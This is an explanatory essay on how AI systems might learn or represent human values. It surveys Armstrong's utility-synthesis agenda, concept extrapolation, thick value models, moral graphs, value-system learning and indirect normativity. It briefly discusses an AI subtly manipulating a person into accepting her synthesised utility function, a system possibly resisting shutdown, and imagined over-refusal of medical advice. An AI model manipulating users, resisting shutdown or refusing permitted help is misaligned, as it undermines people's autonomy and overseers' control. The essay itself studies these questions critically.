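V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x), summed over the outcomes x that o affects

Here r(o) is how much Miriam values *o* for its own sake, and Impact(o, x) is how much better off she expects to be, as far as *x* is concerned, if *o* happens than if it doesn't. Suppose having the flu is worth −100 to her and avoiding it is worth 0, and she thinks her risk is 10% with the vaccine and 40% without it. She doesn't care about vaccination for its own sake, so its value to her is −10 − (−40) = 30. If she were already immune, its value would be 0.

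A crude system that saw Miriam get vaccinated would conclude that she finds vaccinations rewarding and might keep offering her more. A system that used the formula could infer that she wants to avoid the flu, and then that she would like her colleagues to stay at home when they are ill. We can likewise use Ana's concern about emissions to predict what she thinks of a new plane. This seems to me clearly right as an account of how people make such predictions. A list of Miriam's choices, or of how much she wants each thing, leaves out this reasoning.

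But it doesn't answer the impossibility result. If we multiply all of Miriam's values by −1, including the ones she holds for their own sake, the formula still balances. She now values the flu at 100 and vaccination at −30, but if we also assume that she always chooses what she values least, she still gets vaccinated.

We can get the same behaviour from a rational planner by changing Miriam's beliefs. Suppose she enjoys having the flu and thinks the vaccine causes it. She then has a good reason to get vaccinated. De Font-Reaulx handles a similar case, in which Ben picks up a can of anchovies. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. If the AI already knows that Ben hates anchovies, it can infer that he made a mistake. But if the AI learned this from his earlier choices, we have to ask whether those choices reflected what he wanted or were also mistakes.

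The formula is also too flexible, because we can make it true for any values and beliefs Miriam could have by choosing r(o) to fill the gap. She might value avoiding the flu for her health, but value vaccination, scarves and oranges each entirely for their own sake. To predict anything, we have to assume that people value only a fairly small number of things for their own sake and derive the rest from those.

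So the argument has to assume that people mostly pursue what they want, that we have some independent idea of what they believe, that they share many basic wants, and that these basic wants are few. These assumptions are all plausible, and they are good candidates for the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann were looking for. De Font-Reaulx supports them partly by citing neuroscience studies that explain motivation as the brain calculating expected value. But people whose valuation of a mug depends on which question they are asked don't seem to be calculating from a single set of values, so motivation is probably less tightly structured than his formula suggests.

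He leaves open what an AI should do about values that rest on false beliefs, though his formula at least makes such values visible. Suppose a man gets 5 units of pleasure from smoking, values serious illness at −100, and thinks smoking is harmless, so he values smoking at 5. If smoking actually raises his risk of serious illness by 20 percentage points, its value to him is 5 + 0.2 × (−100) = −15. An AI that had stored only "he likes smoking" couldn't make this correction, because it would have no record of what his liking depended on.

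### Wants, beliefs and mistakes

To extrapolate what Pac-Man wants, a system has to separate his wants from his beliefs, or it will send him around the corner into the ghost. It has to separate them from the layout of his maze, or it will send him into a wall. It also has to separate what he wants for its own sake from what he wants as a means, so that it keeps the right wants when the facts change. Finally, it has to separate his wants from his mistakes, which is the hardest of the four because his mistaken moves aren't labeled as mistakes.

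A system that did all this would have learned what motivates a person, which is less than what philosophers like Watson mean by values. A reward function can include cravings and phobias as well as a love of music. Armstrong and Mindermann also acknowledge that their model doesn't yet capture self-determination. For example, if someone played a game imperfectly, an AI that maximised his reward would have reason to take the controls away from him, even if he wanted to play for himself.

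The formalism can represent Watson's distinction, but it doesn't determine how to draw it. Suppose a smoker wishes he could stop. If we put his craving in the reward function, we describe him as a rational man who likes cigarettes. If we put it in the planner, we describe him as a man who wants to be healthy but keeps making the same mistake. Both descriptions fit all of his smoking, yet a helpful AI would bring him cigarettes if it accepted the first and hide them if it accepted the second. He could tell us which description is right, and most of us would believe him, but a system that learns only from his behaviour would need a further assumption to treat his answer as more than another piece of behaviour.

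## Building a utility function from preferences and meta-preferences

Stuart Armstrong further assumes that people's preferences are in their mental models, the small pictures of the world they use when they judge one thing better than another. If a smoker lights up while thinking that he would be better off without cigarettes, that judgement is one of his preferences, even though he acts against it. Armstrong grants that nothing forces us to define preferences this way. But a mental model is more than behaviour, so the proof that behaviour alone can't show what anyone wants doesn't apply to this definition.

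We could instead combine what people choose, what they say and what they regret, since these usually agree. But they sometimes disagree even in settings as familiar as baseball, where some of the 1919 Chicago White Sox were trying to lose games. We can patch each method when we notice it failing, but Armstrong thinks an AI could extend our patches to new cases only if it knew what the methods were supposed to measure.

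In 2019 Armstrong published a research agenda that describes how an AI could build a *utility function* for one person, meaning a rule that scores every possible state of the world. The agenda uses only preferences and meta-preferences, which are preferences about preferences, with no separate layer of values. Armstrong gave this approach at least a 10% chance of producing a safe AI, and a 95% chance of yielding ideas that would help other approaches.

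### Finding the pieces

The process starts with *partial preferences*, which compare situations that differ in one respect while everything else stays the same. In the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong gives the example of someone deciding whether to invite a friend to the cinema. She pictures the film, herself and the friend's presence or absence, and the rest of the universe hardly matters. In *Partial preferences and models*, someone choosing whether to run or walk might be thinking only of the monster behind him. Each partial preference has a weight, which is how strongly the person feels it.

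People have only a few such models in mind at any moment, so the AI has to ask questions. But questions can create preferences, as they may have done for the students who priced and chose bets. Armstrong therefore allows only *one-step hypotheticals*, short descriptions of situations that a person can picture without much persuasion. An AI could ask someone whether she would want sushi if she walked past a certain restaurant, but it couldn't lead her through a long argument first.

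Some short questions produce complicated answers. *Simple and composite partial preferences* asks whether ten firefighters should enter the burning Notre-Dame to save a relic, given a 10% chance of all of them dying. Someone may weigh several things before answering, so Armstrong wants the AI to distinguish such answers from simple ones.

This restriction separates the agenda from Yudkowsky's proposal, which imagines conditions that Armstrong considers too far from ordinary life to count as evidence of what someone prefers now. But many meta-preferences are conditional, as *conditional meta preferences* points out. Someone might say, "If I hear a convincing argument that something is good, I want to prefer it", which would allow the long arguments that the restriction excludes. Armstrong accepts a conditional preference only if a small amount of information, unlikely to manipulate the person,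 could meet its condition.

Next, the AI has to connect the person's thoughts to things in the world. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that we could test these connections by using them to make predictions. If we think a pattern in the brain stands for hunger, it should help us predict that the person will eat. If it helps us predict sex instead, we have misread it. This requires much better knowledge of the brain than we have, although Armstrong hopes an AI could infer some of it indirectly. He considers finding partial preferences the most important part of the project, but says people argue more about how to combine them.

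### Turning them into one score

A person who doesn't want to walk down an alley for fear of muggers has a preference about one alley. The AI would group it with similar preferences and generalise it, perhaps into a dislike of violence and theft anywhere. Then it would put all the generalised preferences on a common scale. Armstrong's method in 2019 was to give the best possible outcome a score of 1 and the average outcome a score of 0:

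u*(o) = (u(o) − average u) / (best u − average u)

Suppose someone rates three evenings 10, 4 and 1 for company. The average is 5, so the scores become 1, −0.2 and −0.8. If she had used 100, 40 and 10, they would be the same, so she can't make company matter more just by using bigger numbers. How much it matters depends on its weight *w*, and the AI adds everything up:

U(o) = Σ w × u*(o), summed over her preferences

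Armstrong thinks adding preferences together will usually find a compromise. For example, someone with both altruistic and murderous urges could do charity work and play violent video games.

Armstrong treats preferences about one's own identity differently from other preferences because he thinks they are more fragile. An example is wanting to understand black holes oneself, rather than wanting somebody to understand them. Suppose a woman wants to be a loyal friend and an honest critic. One possible life scores 9 and 1 on these preferences, and another scores 4 on both. Adding the scores favours the first life, 10 to 8. Armstrong would use something close to the lower score in each life, which favours the second, 4 to 1, and keeps her from losing either part of her identity.

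The choice of scale can create preferences that the agent never had. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes. The robot dislikes seeing an egg move along a conveyor belt towards the exit, but it has no preference between an egg on the belt and an egg on the floor. To compare them, the procedure gives positions on the belt the same average score as the floor. Some positions on the belt then score higher than the floor, as if the robot liked having eggs there. Armstrong calls the result odd and relies on the robot's meta-preferences to remove it.

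### Sweets and health

In a hypothetical example, a man can have sweets or a healthy meal. His preference for sweets has a weight of 5 and his preference for health a weight of 4. He also wants to care more about his health, and the AI applies this meta-preference by multiplying the weight of health by an amount that depends on how strongly he wants this.

| His wish to care more about health | Weight of sweets | Weight of health | Result |
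|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 | Sweets |
| Weak, multiplies by 1.1 | 5 | 4.4 | Sweets |
| Strong, multiplies by 1.5 | 5 | 6 | Healthy meal |

The result changes when the multiplier passes 1.25. The man's wish counts in proportion to its strength and doesn't win just because it is about another want. This also avoids the regress that troubled Frankfurt, because a preference can have weight without a higher one endorsing it.

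Armstrong's default method also gives a better result for Huckleberry Finn than siding with his higher-order wants would. Armstrong says that a weak meta-preference need not overrule a strong love for someone, or empathy for an enemy. If Huck's feeling for Jim is strong enough, it can outweigh his wish to be harder. But an addict's craving may also be very strong, and the method doesn't favour long-term preferences over short-term ones. Armstrong expects most people's meta-preferences to favour the long-term ones, but an addict whose meta-preferences don't would get the drug.

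The robot's meta-preferences add to or subtract from the weights of its preferences instead of multiplying them. Its meta-preference for treating eggs and cubes alike brings their weights closer together but isn't strong enough to make them equal. Its meta-preference that only the sorting bins should matter reduces the weight of its preferences about the belt to zero.

A person can have preferences about the method too. She might want simple principles to get extra weight, or want the AI to trust her less when her answers vary. In the robot's case, the AI computes one utility function by the standard method and another that penalises inconsistent answers, then mixes the two. The mixture depends partly on a default weight for the standard method, which the designer has to choose because the robot has no preference about it.

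### Why a utility function

Armstrong knows that people don't have utility functions, but he wants to build one because he thinks anything else will drift. Someone with circular preferences among desserts, like the stamp collector's among stamps, will probably stop swapping once she notices the circle, but the dessert she ends up with depends on where she started. Armstrong expects people to remove such inconsistencies as they learn to change their own minds, and he thinks some investment bankers have already trained themselves to behave almost like money maximisers. He would rather choose a good utility function now than have one arise by accident. Utility functions are also easier to transfer between agents or situations.

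He adds that a utility function can capture almost any preferences. It can represent a strict rule-follower by giving 1 to obeying every rule and 0 to breaking any. This answers the complaint that utility functions are too simple to describe people, but it also means that deciding to use one settles very little, and most of the difficulty is in choosing the weights. Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors object in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that some values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale applies to them. The cellist may have no rate at which she would trade quiet for rent, but Armstrong's procedure would assign her one.

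### Wanting to date the wrong person

In an example from the agenda, a man wants to date someone because he wrongly thinks it would make him happy and respected. The AI would record that he wants happiness and respect, and steer him away from the person.

As with the smoker who thought cigarettes were harmless, the AI can make this correction only if it knows what the want depends on. Armstrong says that people don't distinguish well between what they want for its own sake and what they want as a means.

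A one-step hypothetical might help. The AI could ask, "Would you still want to date her if it made you miserable?" If he says no, it can drop the preference. If he says yes because he loves her, part of the preference survives, much as the believer's humility survives without God in Armstrong's *Being wrong in ethics*. But people often can't predict how they would feel, so his answer could be another mistake.

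### Preferences about themselves

Armstrong orders meta-preferences and lets each one apply only to those below it. This excludes preferences that apply to themselves, such as "All simple meta-preferences should count for less," which is itself a simple meta-preference and so reduces its own weight. Armstrong doesn't solve these cases in the agenda, though he thinks the purely logical ones are manageable.

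He worries more that people dislike having someone else tell them what they value. He expects almost anyone to reject the finished utility function just because a machine produced it, and the procedure can't satisfy a preference for rejecting whatever it produces. He suggests letting the person help build the function, and says that if we were confident it was safe, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate the person into accepting it. A commenter replied that people who discovered the manipulation would rebel even more. That seems right. Someone's refusal is also evidence of what she prefers, so an AI that manipulates her out of it is no longer just representing her preferences.

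### Locking in bad meta-preferences

The procedure corrects factual errors but not cruelty. Armstrong accepts that an evil person's utility function will be evil, so the former Klansman's utility function could have been racist.

In an online discussion of the scheme, a commenter objected that many people have terrible meta-preferences. People's meta-preferences also differ, and if moral realism is true, those that lead to conflicting moral conclusions can't all be right. The commenter would worry less about applying the scheme to a philosopher such as William MacAskill, but feared that applying it to everyone would lock in their values before anyone had worked out how to answer philosophical questions reliably.

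Armstrong replied that where someone's meta-preferences are terrible, he would give more weight to their ordinary preferences. He also said that realists had yet to define their terms and prove their claims. If they produced strong evidence, he could build it into the procedure, or tell people about it and let them adjust their preferences. He aims for an adequate outcome because he doesn't think there is a best one.

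The first reply could help the man who was ashamed of his attraction to men. But counting weights won't show that his shame is one of the terrible meta-preferences, so the designer would have to decide that by a standard of her own. A related problem is that many people want to keep improving morally. They could still learn facts and skills after the AI had fixed their utility functions, but Armstrong admits that this doesn't capture everything he or anyone else means by moral improvement.

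### Nothing to check the answer against

Another commenter argued that the utility function would be in the AI's model of the person rather than in the person herself. Once we have chosen a model and a way of extracting preferences from it, no "actual preferences" remain for the AI to check its answer against. It can only try to model people as they want to be modelled.

Armstrong agreed, and said this was one reason he calls the process synthesising a utility function rather than learning one. He can still call a result a failure, because some of our fears about the whole process can't be expressed as partial preferences. He would let people use a few of these fears to check the finished function. But this check relies on human judgement again, and there is no independent way to tell whether that judgement is sound.

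He relies on the result being robust to small changes in how values are weighted. In the interview he compares giving equal weight to total and average utilitarianism (maximising the sum of everyone's welfare or the average) with weighting them 45 to 55. A powerful AI might create a very different world in each case, but he thinks both should be about equally acceptable to us, provided the AI has included everything else we care about. Someone who barely distinguishes the two weightings now has little ground for calling either world a disaster because of the weighting, but it could still be one for her if the AI left out something she cares about.

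*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* objects that the agenda has too many hand-designed parts. Researchers once used hand-designed features to recognise images, but much larger models with far fewer such features did better. The piece adds that people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if an AI acted on them. The Future of Life Institute's interviewer raised the broader lesson that more computing power has tended to beat built-in human expertise. Armstrong answered that on those problems, such as winning a game or classifying images, researchers can check whether the system succeeded. With preferences, there is no ideal outcome to compare with, so more data can't tell us whether the AI has oversimplified them. The lack of such a check is a good reason to state the assumptions openly, but it also makes a wrong assumption hard to detect.

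### Do meta-preferences do the work of values?

In Armstrong's scheme, meta-preferences only partly separate what a person values from what they merely prefer. If Ben wishes to lose his fear of flying, that wish lowers the fear's weight, so the AI could help him overcome it. Watson would say the AI was siding with what Ben values. But if Ben had no such wish, his fear would keep its full weight, even if he saw nothing good in it.

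Ana's partial preferences explain why she would choose the zero-emission plane, because they record that she is comparing pollution and not just vehicles. Meta-preferences don't explain that choice. The dating example requires a different kind of information, a record of which wants depend on which others.

Armstrong can do without a separate layer called "values" because he divides their role among the weighted comparisons, the meta-preferences and the links between means and ends. An AI that stored all three would have much of what other people would call a representation of someone's values. That representation would still leave out Watson's idea that some considerations have authority because the person judges them good. In Armstrong's scheme, such a judgement has influence only according to its weight.

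### When concepts come apart

The commenter who raised the lock-in objection also asked how an AI could generalise a preference for positive conscious experiences. To apply it to every possible universe, the AI would have to know which physical systems are conscious, and people answer such questions by doing philosophy. Armstrong had written that standard machine learning should be able to generalise preferences. He agreed that it couldn't yet solve this problem, but said the problem belonged to the step that connects a person's concepts to the world.

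Armstrong's robot faces a small version of the problem when purple cubes arrive. It could ignore them, treat them as partly red, or put them in the bins in between. Each rule is consistent with its earlier preferences. Armstrong says the choice will depend on how the learning system extends concepts, on the designer's defaults, or on the robot's meta-preferences.

By 2022 Armstrong had made this problem the centre of his work at the company Aligned AI. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he uses *model splintering* to mean the breakdown of the concepts behind a goal, and *concept extrapolation* to mean extending those concepts to a new situation. His team's test used pictures of smiling people with "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with "sad" written on them. A system could learn to recognise either the faces or the writing. Given a smiling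 face marked "sad", it should detect that the face and the writing conflict and produce both possible goals.

In a similar example, agents in the video game CoinRun learned to go right, where the coin had always been, and ignored the coin when it was somewhere else. Armstrong thought the methods his team had used on images could help here too, but he described them as a way to develop a theory, not a method ready for a powerful AI. Asking a person which goal she meant was only a stopgap. He thought it would be harder to make sure the candidates included the right goal.

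The work on images did show that new situations can help a system find ambiguities before anyone tells it which goal to pursue. If every training picture shows two zeros or two ones, the system could rely on the top digit, the bottom digit or hundreds of smaller curves. Unlabelled pictures with a zero above a one show that the two digits can vary separately, so the system needs to consider them as different goals.

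The interviewer, Daniel Filan, imagined a rule on which someone wants a high bank balance until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, and a low one afterwards. The rule fits everything the person has done so far. Armstrong often suggests compromising between possible extrapolations, but he acknowledged that this doesn't work when they are exact opposites. He replied that such a rule is needlessly complicated and that human values rarely reverse for no reason. He also appealed to meta-preferences, since most people would say they didn't want their values to reverse that way.

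That reply works well for the bank balance, because almost everyone agrees about it, but people disagree about whether a detailed simulation of a brain would be conscious. An AI could discover that something can behave like a conscious being without having a biological brain, and it could list both the behavior and the brain as candidates for what someone cares about. It might learn from her meta-preferences only that she wants to get the answer right.

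## Storing values explicitly or simulating reflection

An AI acting for this woman could store what she cares about in enough detail to work out which beings matter to her, which requires a format for recording her values. Or it could predict what she would conclude after ten years of studying consciousness, without storing her values. That requires a very good model of her, and somebody has to decide whether the AI should follow the conclusion it predicts.

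### The reasons behind a ranking

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues for recording more than preferences. Zhi-Xuan and co-authors call "preference" a *thin* concept because someone who states a preference tells us that she ranks one option above another but not why. *Thick* concepts such as beauty, humour and health describe a thing as well as evaluating it. On their view, people construct preferences from thick concepts, so a system has to identify which concepts someone used before it can extend her preferences to new options. In the same way, an observer had to know what Ana and Ben were responding to before he could place the new plane.

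They propose to model a decision in three stages: evaluate, commensurate and decide. The cellist first judges two flats separately by how quiet they are and by how much money the rent leaves her. Then she weighs these judgements against each other, as far as she can. Finally she acts on the resulting order, which may have gaps. If she can't weigh quiet against rent, the flats stay unranked. The model can also record why she made a trade-off. If she paid for quiet because she had an audition in the spring, a system with that record could ask her again in the summer.

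A simpler design would treat each value as a measurable feature of the options and learn a weight for it. Zhi-Xuan and co-authors object that applying an evaluative concept can take a lot of reasoning. To judge whether an action is helpful, for example, we have to work out what someone is trying to do and whether the action brought that person closer to doing it. They think language models may have learned the approximate meanings of words like "helpful", and suggest using that knowledge inside a more structured model of how people decide.

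They don't claim that people go through all three stages every time or that the brain stores values separately. People often act out of habit instead. So their argument supports recording a person's values to make sense of what she does, but her brain may not contain a matching list.

The system would still have to separate values from mistakes. They suggest assuming that people use their limited time and attention sensibly. A habit then saves the effort of planning, and a choice made after long thought is better evidence of what someone wants than a snap decision. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann said we need, and it rules out the idea that Pac-Man wants to die but is perfectly bad at it. It helps less with a smoker who has thought about cigarettes for years and still smokes.

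### Why plain text may be too loose

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) argues that preferences mix values with everything else that affects choice. Someone who puts her career before her relationships may be ambitious or may be giving in to social pressure, and her ranking is the same either way. Economists can exclude choices that people make while addicted or badly informed, but deciding which choices to exclude requires some view of what matters to people. Deciding which questions to ask requires one too. An interviewer who wants to know whether someone values integrity has to realise that questions about keeping promises under pressure are relevant.

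Instead of relying on preferences, developers often write down in ordinary language what an AI should value. Edelman and colleagues think this is too loose, and give the example of an AI told to be helpful. A student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The AI could conclude that giving the answers helps her pass, that refusing helps her learn, or that explaining the ideas without the answers does some of both. Slogans cause a different problem. If a person contributes "Family Values" to a public consultation, the two words don't show whether they are declaring a political loyalty or have detailed concerns about children's welfare.

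These failures are imagined, not observed in tests, and one more sentence about coursework would settle the exam case. *Full-Stack Alignment* replies that every added sentence interacts unpredictably with the others, so adding "but be safe" might make a system refuse all medical advice. Experiments are needed to determine whether today's models are that erratic.

Edelman and colleagues instead favour a *thick model of value*, which has rules about what can count as a value. They compare these rules to a grammar, which limits how people form sentences without dictating what they say. A rule might admit only things that people care about for their own sake, or only those they have relied on in real moral situations. It might also require a new value to improve on an old one. When honesty and tact conflict, for example, respect for the other person may explain when each should come first, which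 would make it an improvement on both.

They apply this to a user who says she is interested in "healthy living". A system that treated her words as a target might try to perfect her blood tests. A system with a thick model would ask what matters to her about being healthy, and might learn that she wants vitality and the joy of physical activity. If she injured her knee and had to stop dancing, the first system would look for any exercise that produced the same test results, while the second would look for one she could enjoy.

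Edelman and colleagues admit that thick models are still mostly theoretical and that few exist. Zhi-Xuan is a lead author of both papers, so they are not independent criticisms of preferences.

### Value cards and the moral graph

Designers often treat clicks, purchases and votes as conclusive evidence of what people want. Edelman (2021) rejected this, but he also didn't want experts to impose better values. He thought people could be wise about their own lives even if their clicks didn't show it, so designers needed another source of information about people's values.

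Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, propose such a source, which they call *moral graph elicitation*. It starts with a difficult request to an AI. In one case, participants considered how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is thinking about an abortion. A language model interviews each participant about what she would pay attention to in choosing a good response, and her answer becomes a *values card*. The paper defines values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental", which excludes slogans and things people want only as means, such as getting rich.

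According to Edelman and colleagues, some participants began the interviews with a response like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". On reflection, they attended to whether the girl could consult trusted mentors with more life experience, and whether she could connect her choice to her own faith and conscience. Someone who disagreed with them about abortion could accept both considerations.

Participants then compare cards. They judge whether a person would become wiser, in this particular situation, by following one value instead of another. Each judgement produces an entry with three parts:

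(context, card 1, card 2), where card 2 is the wiser one

We can draw each entry as an arrow from the first card to the second. The arrows make up the *moral graph*, and an algorithm uses them to find the values that the group considers wisest. Because every entry includes a context, a card about consulting mentors could rank first in the girl's case but lower when someone asks for help in an emergency.

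The trial used a representative sample of Americans, and 89% agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value did not win. That is impressive for a procedure that included a question about abortion. But participants could find the procedure fair even if their cards were bad at predicting what they would want in a new case. The method also doesn't cover how to use the winning cards to produce an answer for the girl.

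It is hard to know whether the interviewer helped the participants who quoted the Bible discover what they cared about or talked them into something milder. Edelman and colleagues raise this worry about plain text, where they say it is hard to tell what users would have said themselves from what they merely accepted when a model suggested it. A card has a stricter format than a paragraph, but it comes from the same kind of conversation. Interviewing people again some months later, with a different interviewer, would give some idea of how much the first interviewer had contributed.

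The arrows are also comparisons, so the graph still depends on preferences, though these are preferences among values. If a whole community shared the shame of the man who was attracted to men, its members might sincerely judge that resisting the attraction was wiser than accepting it. As with Armstrong's seven selves, each step in a chain of arrows could also look wise, yet the last card could appall the people who wrote the first. The graph does offer a protection that Armstrong's selves lacked, because anyone can read the whole chain before accepting where it leads.

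### Scores and weights

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, store values as numbers. They separate what a value means from how much it matters to a particular agent. For each named value *i*, a function Aᵢ scores how well an option *e* serves it. Together these scores form the *grounding*:

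G(e) = (A₁(e), A₂(e), …, Aₘ(e))

An agent's *value system* is its ranking of the options once it has combined the scores. In the tests, each agent *j* combines them with its own weights:

Fⱼ(e) = w₁A₁(e) + w₂A₂(e) + … + wₘAₘ(e)

The paper illustrates this with a driver who considers efficiency twice as important as sustainability.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | 2 × efficiency + sustainability |
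|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The driver takes the highway, although it is slower, because it saves so much fuel. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that such results depend on the units. If we halved every sustainability score, the city centre would score −4.6 and the highway −4.8, and the driver would go through the city. So we need to know the scales to interpret a record that efficiency matters "twice as much".

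The system learns the scores first. Watching someone always choose the best option doesn't reveal how she ranks the others, so experts compare pairs of options on one value at a time and indicate how large the difference is. The target for each comparison is:

y = exp(A(e₁)) / (exp(A(e₁)) + exp(A(e₂)))

A tie gives 0.5. If e₁ is the city route and e₂ the highway, *y* is about 0.57 for efficiency and 0.31 for sustainability. A neural network adjusts its scores until they reproduce these numbers. The system then adjusts the weights for a particular agent until an agent with those weights would visit the same places and take the same actions as often as the real one does.

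They tested the method in two simulated worlds. In one, firefighters weigh professionalism (good firefighting practice) against proximity (saving lives above all else). In the other, drivers cross a network of 714 road segments adapted from a map of Shanghai, and care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. When the system combined the learned scores with the agents' true weights, it correctly ranked at least 98.7% of test pairs on average in the firefighters' world and every pair in the drivers' world. It also recovered the firefighters' weights to within 0.002.

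The drivers' weights were harder to recover. One simulated driver had a weight of 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, but the system learned 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. The learned weights still reproduced the driver's routes, because cars in this world also tend to burn less fuel on faster roads. When the system compared random pairs of routes, including bad ones, it agreed with the driver 95% of the time.

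A new road could expose the error. Suppose the city opens a motorway that is 2 points better than the driver's usual route for efficiency, 7 points worse for sustainability and equally comfortable. The driver would gain 0.67 × 2 = 1.34 by taking it. By the learned weights, he would lose 0.148 × 7 − 0.447 × 2, or about 0.14, so a system acting for him would avoid it. Storing the weights explicitly didn't prevent this mistake, but it would let the driver look at the 0.148 and point out that he doesn't care about fuel.

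These tests show that the method works when its assumptions are true. The simulated agents do add up weighted scores, they agree about what each value means, and they consider anything besides their values only to break ties. Somebody has to list the relevant values in advance, and in the weight-learning tests the system also had access to each agent's complete decision rule, whereas a real observer would have only a sample of choices. The simulated agents also have no cravings or phobias. If the method were applied to a smoker, it would record that he cares little about his health, which is the error that an explicit layer of values was supposed to avoid. The scores also add up step by step, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that such rewards can't easily represent a wish to keep a promise unless the description of each step includes the promise.

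A companion paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), extends the approach to groups. All agents share one set of scores, and agents with similar priorities share a set of weights. With 15 simulated firefighters, the method matched the agents' overall preferences in 96.8% of test comparisons, compared with 92.2% for an existing algorithm. With 28 simulated drivers who cared about achievement, safety and comfort, the figures were 90.8% and 89.0%.

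The learned meanings of the drivers' values were less reliable. The scores for comfort agreed with the drivers' judgements of comfort in only about 75% of test comparisons. Someone who inspected the system might trust the component labelled "comfort" despite these disagreements.

### Predicting the person's own conclusion

Some researchers would rather not describe anybody's values in advance. They would define an AI's goal through a process that could be expected to identify the right goal, a strategy known as *indirect normativity*. Paul Christiano's version works roughly like this:

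1. Detailed data about a person's brain and behaviour pick out a mathematical model of her.
2. We imagine this model in a safe virtual setting, with an extremely powerful computer and as much time as she wants.
3. When she has finished thinking, she writes down a utility function.
4. The AI's goal is to maximise whatever function she would write.

The AI doesn't have to run the simulation, which would be impossibly large. It can estimate the result, as a mathematician can know that a number is even without calculating all its digits. For instance, it might be confident from the start that the simulated person wouldn't choose a world with no living things in it. In Christiano's proposal, nobody has to write down her values before the process begins, but she still has to produce an explicit account of them at the end, using much better tools than we have.

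In *Alignment*, Oleg Trott suggests a simpler version, which would instruct a very good language model to do what a chosen person, "having considered this carefully for a while, would have wanted you to do". Trott means the person as she was before superintelligent AI existed, so the system can't make its task easier by changing what she wants now, as a music service could by changing the cellist's tastes. Trott leaves open whether the system would resist being turned off, since that depends on what it predicts she would have wanted.

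A commenter replied that a model trained only to predict text would not follow this instruction, but would produce whatever text usually comes after such an instruction on the internet. Predicting text works for a proof that there are infinitely many primes, because most published proofs are correct. It fails for the blueprints of a working fusion power plant, because nobody knows how to build one and any blueprints online are fictional or wrong. Asking for a person's conclusions after long reflection is more like asking for the blueprints.

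The objection is strong against the model Trott describes, which was trained only to predict text. Developers now also train models to carry out tasks, and such a model might actually try to work out what the person would conclude. But much of that training relies on people judging the model's answers, and no judge knows what someone would have thought after years of reflection. Another commenter distinguishes defining this goal from building a machine that reliably pursues it, and Trott's instruction addresses only the first problem.

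### What an accurate simulation contains

Suppose we did have an accurate simulation of Pac-Man. To find out what he would do if he could see every ghost, we could tell the simulated Pac-Man where the ghosts are and watch him, without knowing how much he likes fruit or fears capture. Similarly, we could tell a simulated Ana about the zero-emission plane, and she would book a ticket. By questioning the simulation, we could learn anything we could learn from a card describing what Ana cares about. The simulation contains her values in this sense, even if no part of it stores them separately.

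This approach also avoids the problem of Pac-Man's opposite wants. A commenter on *Alignment* cites Christiano's own account of that problem, which remains hard even with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any series of observations. But the table includes what she would say after years of reading and thinking, and a system that acts on this answer doesn't need her reward function. It also relies on a normative assumption, that her answer should be followed. If she goes wrong in the last month of her reflection, the method cannot identify her conclusion as mistaken.

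Real systems will have only approximate simulations. A model trained on Ana's past journeys might have learned only that she ranks planes last, and its simulated Ana would then refuse the new plane. To get this case right, the model must have learned that she responds to emissions. So an algorithm that extrapolates needs information about what people care about, but it could in principle use that information without keeping it in a separate component.

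People lose a good deal if they can't inspect the simulated reflection. Suppose a simulated cellist reflects for a thousand years and then asks for a world without music. She may have discovered something important or become bored, or a small error in the model may have grown until she was no longer much like the real cellist. We couldn't tell which from the request alone. We could ask for her reasons, but they might not be her real motive, just as Fred had a reason for killing Steve that wasn't his. If the system had also stored a card about her love of playing, someone could notice the conflict and ask the real cellist about it before acting.

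However, a card doesn't remove the need for simulation. Someone who wrote "trusted mentors" on a card may never have considered whether a chatbot could be one. A system that applies her card to that case has to predict what she would say, and people may be unable to inspect how it does so. An explicit record is therefore more useful for checking predictions than for replacing them.

One of Trott's commenters thinks the best protection is to stop extrapolating early. He guesses that extrapolation gives fairly consistent results for a person who is, say, twice as intelligent and thinks for ten times as long, but that with unlimited resources it might end up in any of many places. He compares this to a valley that looks smooth from afar but has many separate low points. No one has measured how far extrapolation can go before the results diverge. Stopping early would also keep what Yudkowsky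 calls "distance" short, so the real person could still follow the argument and say no.

### Norms for a role

A human tutor knows from his role that he shouldn't write a student's take-home exam, even without a complete account of what she cares about. Zhi-Xuan and co-authors want AI systems to similarly follow standards that suit their roles and that the people affected have negotiated. A system with a narrow job would follow the standards for that job, and a general-purpose assistant would follow an ideal of what a good assistant does. People with conflicting values could then use different systems for different purposes, and no one would have to combine everybody's preferences into a single ranking.

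This makes much extrapolation unnecessary. If an assistant learns that the city will dig up the street by the park, it can tell the cellist and let her choose a flat. To do this, it needs to know that she cares about noise, which she can tell it herself, but not what she would want after a thousand years or whether she would still love music then.

Somebody still has to interpret a role's norms in unusual cases. Edelman and colleagues describe AI moderators that enforce a ban on slurs so rigidly that they exclude members of minorities who have reclaimed the words. They suggest that a moderator could consider which rule the people affected would agree to. But the moderator would then have to predict the outcome of a discussion that hasn't taken place, so this approach still requires a modest simulation of reflection.

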